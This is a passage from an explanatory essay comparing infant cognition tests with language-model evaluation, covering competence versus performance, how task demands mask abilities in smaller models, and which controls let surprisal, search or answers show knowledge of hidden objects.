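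Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They propose applying to language models the distinction linguists make between a person's competence (what they know) and performance (what they do with it). A model's competence would be the information in its probabilities, and its performance would be its response to a prompt.

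The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. A tired or distracted person may make a mistake and correct it given more time, but extra time doesn't change the probabilities a model computes from the same input. He therefore argues that a model's failures show gaps in its knowledge. Hu and Levy point out that models often do better when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. If a model solves a problem in one format, failing in another doesn't show that it lacks all the relevant information. But improvement alone doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge, because examples may teach it something new and reasoning may produce an answer that wasn't available before.

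Their experiments are limited as evidence about hidden facts because the models are old, the prompts contained no examples, and none of the tasks required tracking something out of sight. A comparable test would measure surprisal in the story of Sally's marble, then ask the same model where Sally will look.

### Do small models suffer more from difficult tests?

If tests of infants and models share this problem, adding task demands should hurt the least capable models most. Hu and Frank (2024) tested this prediction in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They informally define a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting a sum in a story adds a demand because the model must also understand the story, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

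They measured a demand gap:

$$\text{demand gap} = \text{accuracy with low demands} - \text{accuracy with high demands}$$

One comparison, on number puzzles and trick questions, was between choosing an answer and producing one. For example, a chair and a coat together cost \$13, and the chair costs \$10 more than the coat. The coat costs \$1.50, but many people first think of \$3. The model passes the low-demand test if it gives \$1.50 a higher probability than \$3. To pass the high-demand test, it has to write the right answer. The other comparison, on word prediction and grammar, was between reading the model's probabilities and asking it a question.

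Across the four kinds of task, the more demanding method gave lower scores. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Hu and Frank conclude that demanding tests can hide abilities, especially in weaker models, as they do in young children.

The gap may also shrink because two scores have less room to differ as both approach 100%. This doesn't affect the finding that the method matters, but it makes the gap a poor measure of how much task demands affect a strong model.

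The trick question also shows that a model can pass a low-demand test even if most of the answers it writes are wrong. Suppose a model gives \$1.50, the right answer, a probability of 12%, \$3 a probability of 8%, and other responses the remaining 80%. The choice test detects the model's real preference for \$1.50 over \$3, which sampling would usually miss, but the model would write \$1.50 in only about one of eight attempts.

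Models do not always do worse when they have to produce an answer. Hu and Frank cite a 2024 study by West and others in which models were often better at producing answers than at choosing between them. The options in that study included wrong answers designed to be tempting, so the difficulty of a test depends on the alternatives as well as the type of response.

### Which way does the masking run?

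A wrong response doesn't always mean that the relevant knowledge is missing. Ten-month-olds search better when standing up, and language models can assign the right probabilities but still answer questions wrongly. Video generators and multimodal models that answer questions about videos may likewise hold information that their output doesn't show.

A model can pass a passive test with only a slight preference for the correct ending, since pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the preference. It may also favour that ending for the wrong reason, as some OLMo 2 models did because of the word "thinks". A prompt that added demands might lower such a model's score, but the higher score wouldn't be a purer measure of its knowledge of beliefs. Hu and Levy can treat next-word probabilities as the true measure of word prediction because those probabilities are the model's predictions. For hidden facts,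 an experimenter first has to show that the probabilities depend on the fact and not on a phrase that usually accompanies it.

The active response may also be better than the passive one when a model reasons before answering. The probability of an answer at the end of a story reflects what the model can compute in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can return to the events and work through them in order. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, Claude did better when it reasoned first, which shows that a quick response can underestimate what a model can work out. However, that study compared two kinds of answer rather than an answer with surprisal. Children's search tasks have no close equivalent, because toddlers can't write out intermediate steps before they search.

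Limited access makes it hard to compare the two measures in commercial models. Hu and Levy couldn't include chat models such as GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide their word probabilities, and the company withdrew another option for getting word probabilities just before their paper was accepted. Outside researchers who can only ask a model questions can't tell whether it predicts correctly even when it answers wrongly.

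### What each response can support

The opening section distinguished three claims. A subject may respond differently to two events, retain information about a hidden thing, or use that information in its expectations and behaviour. The type of response alone can't show which claim is justified, because each claim also depends on the controls.

| Response | Difference claim | Retention claim | Use claim |
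|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time, prediction error or surprisal | Supported by a reliable difference within matched pairs | Supported if only the history differs and simpler cues are excluded | Supported for expectations if changing a hidden property changes the response |
| Exploring an object after a violation | Supported if infants explore it more than after a normal event | Supported under the same conditions as for looking | Supported for behaviour after the outcome is visible |
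| Searching or approaching | Supported if the choice depends on where the object went | Supported if nothing visible marks the right place | Supported for behaviour towards the hidden object |
| Answering a question or continuing a scene | Supported if the response changes with the earlier events | Supported if the question and the last visible scene give nothing away | Supported for that response, but not automatically for other actions |

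An active response is not always stronger evidence of knowledge than passive surprise. A toddler who always opens the middle door will sometimes find the ball, and a generator that always shows a ball coming out of a tunnel will often be right. A search test that doesn't control for such habits is therefore weaker evidence than a looking-time test in which two groups see the same ending but respond differently because of what they saw earlier.

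Failures need their own control, which Munakata and colleagues provided with the transparent screen. If a subject can perform the action when the object is visible, a failure when it is hidden can't be due to the action alone. For a language model, the equivalent is to state the hidden fact just before the question. If the model still answers wrongly, the problem lies in the question or the response, and the test provides little evidence about whether the model kept track of the fact.

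The strongest evidence would come from measuring both surprise and search in the same subject, with the same hidden object. Every version of the test would end with the same visible scene and differ only in the earlier events. Moving the object to another hiding place should then change both which outcome is surprising and where the subject searches. With infants, an experimenter could lengthen the delay and check whether both responses fail at the same point or one fails sooner. Search failing first would fit the graded account, although separate memories that fade at different rates could produce the same pattern.

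Models allow a more direct test, which would extend the experiment proposed for the key that moves between boxes. An experimenter could edit the key's location in a language model's internal state, then measure the surprisal of each possible ending, ask the model where the key is, and let it open a box in a simulated room. If all three responses shifted to the new location, they would depend on the same stored information. If only the surprisal shifted, the answer and the action must depend on something else, such as information the model retrieves again from the earlier text.
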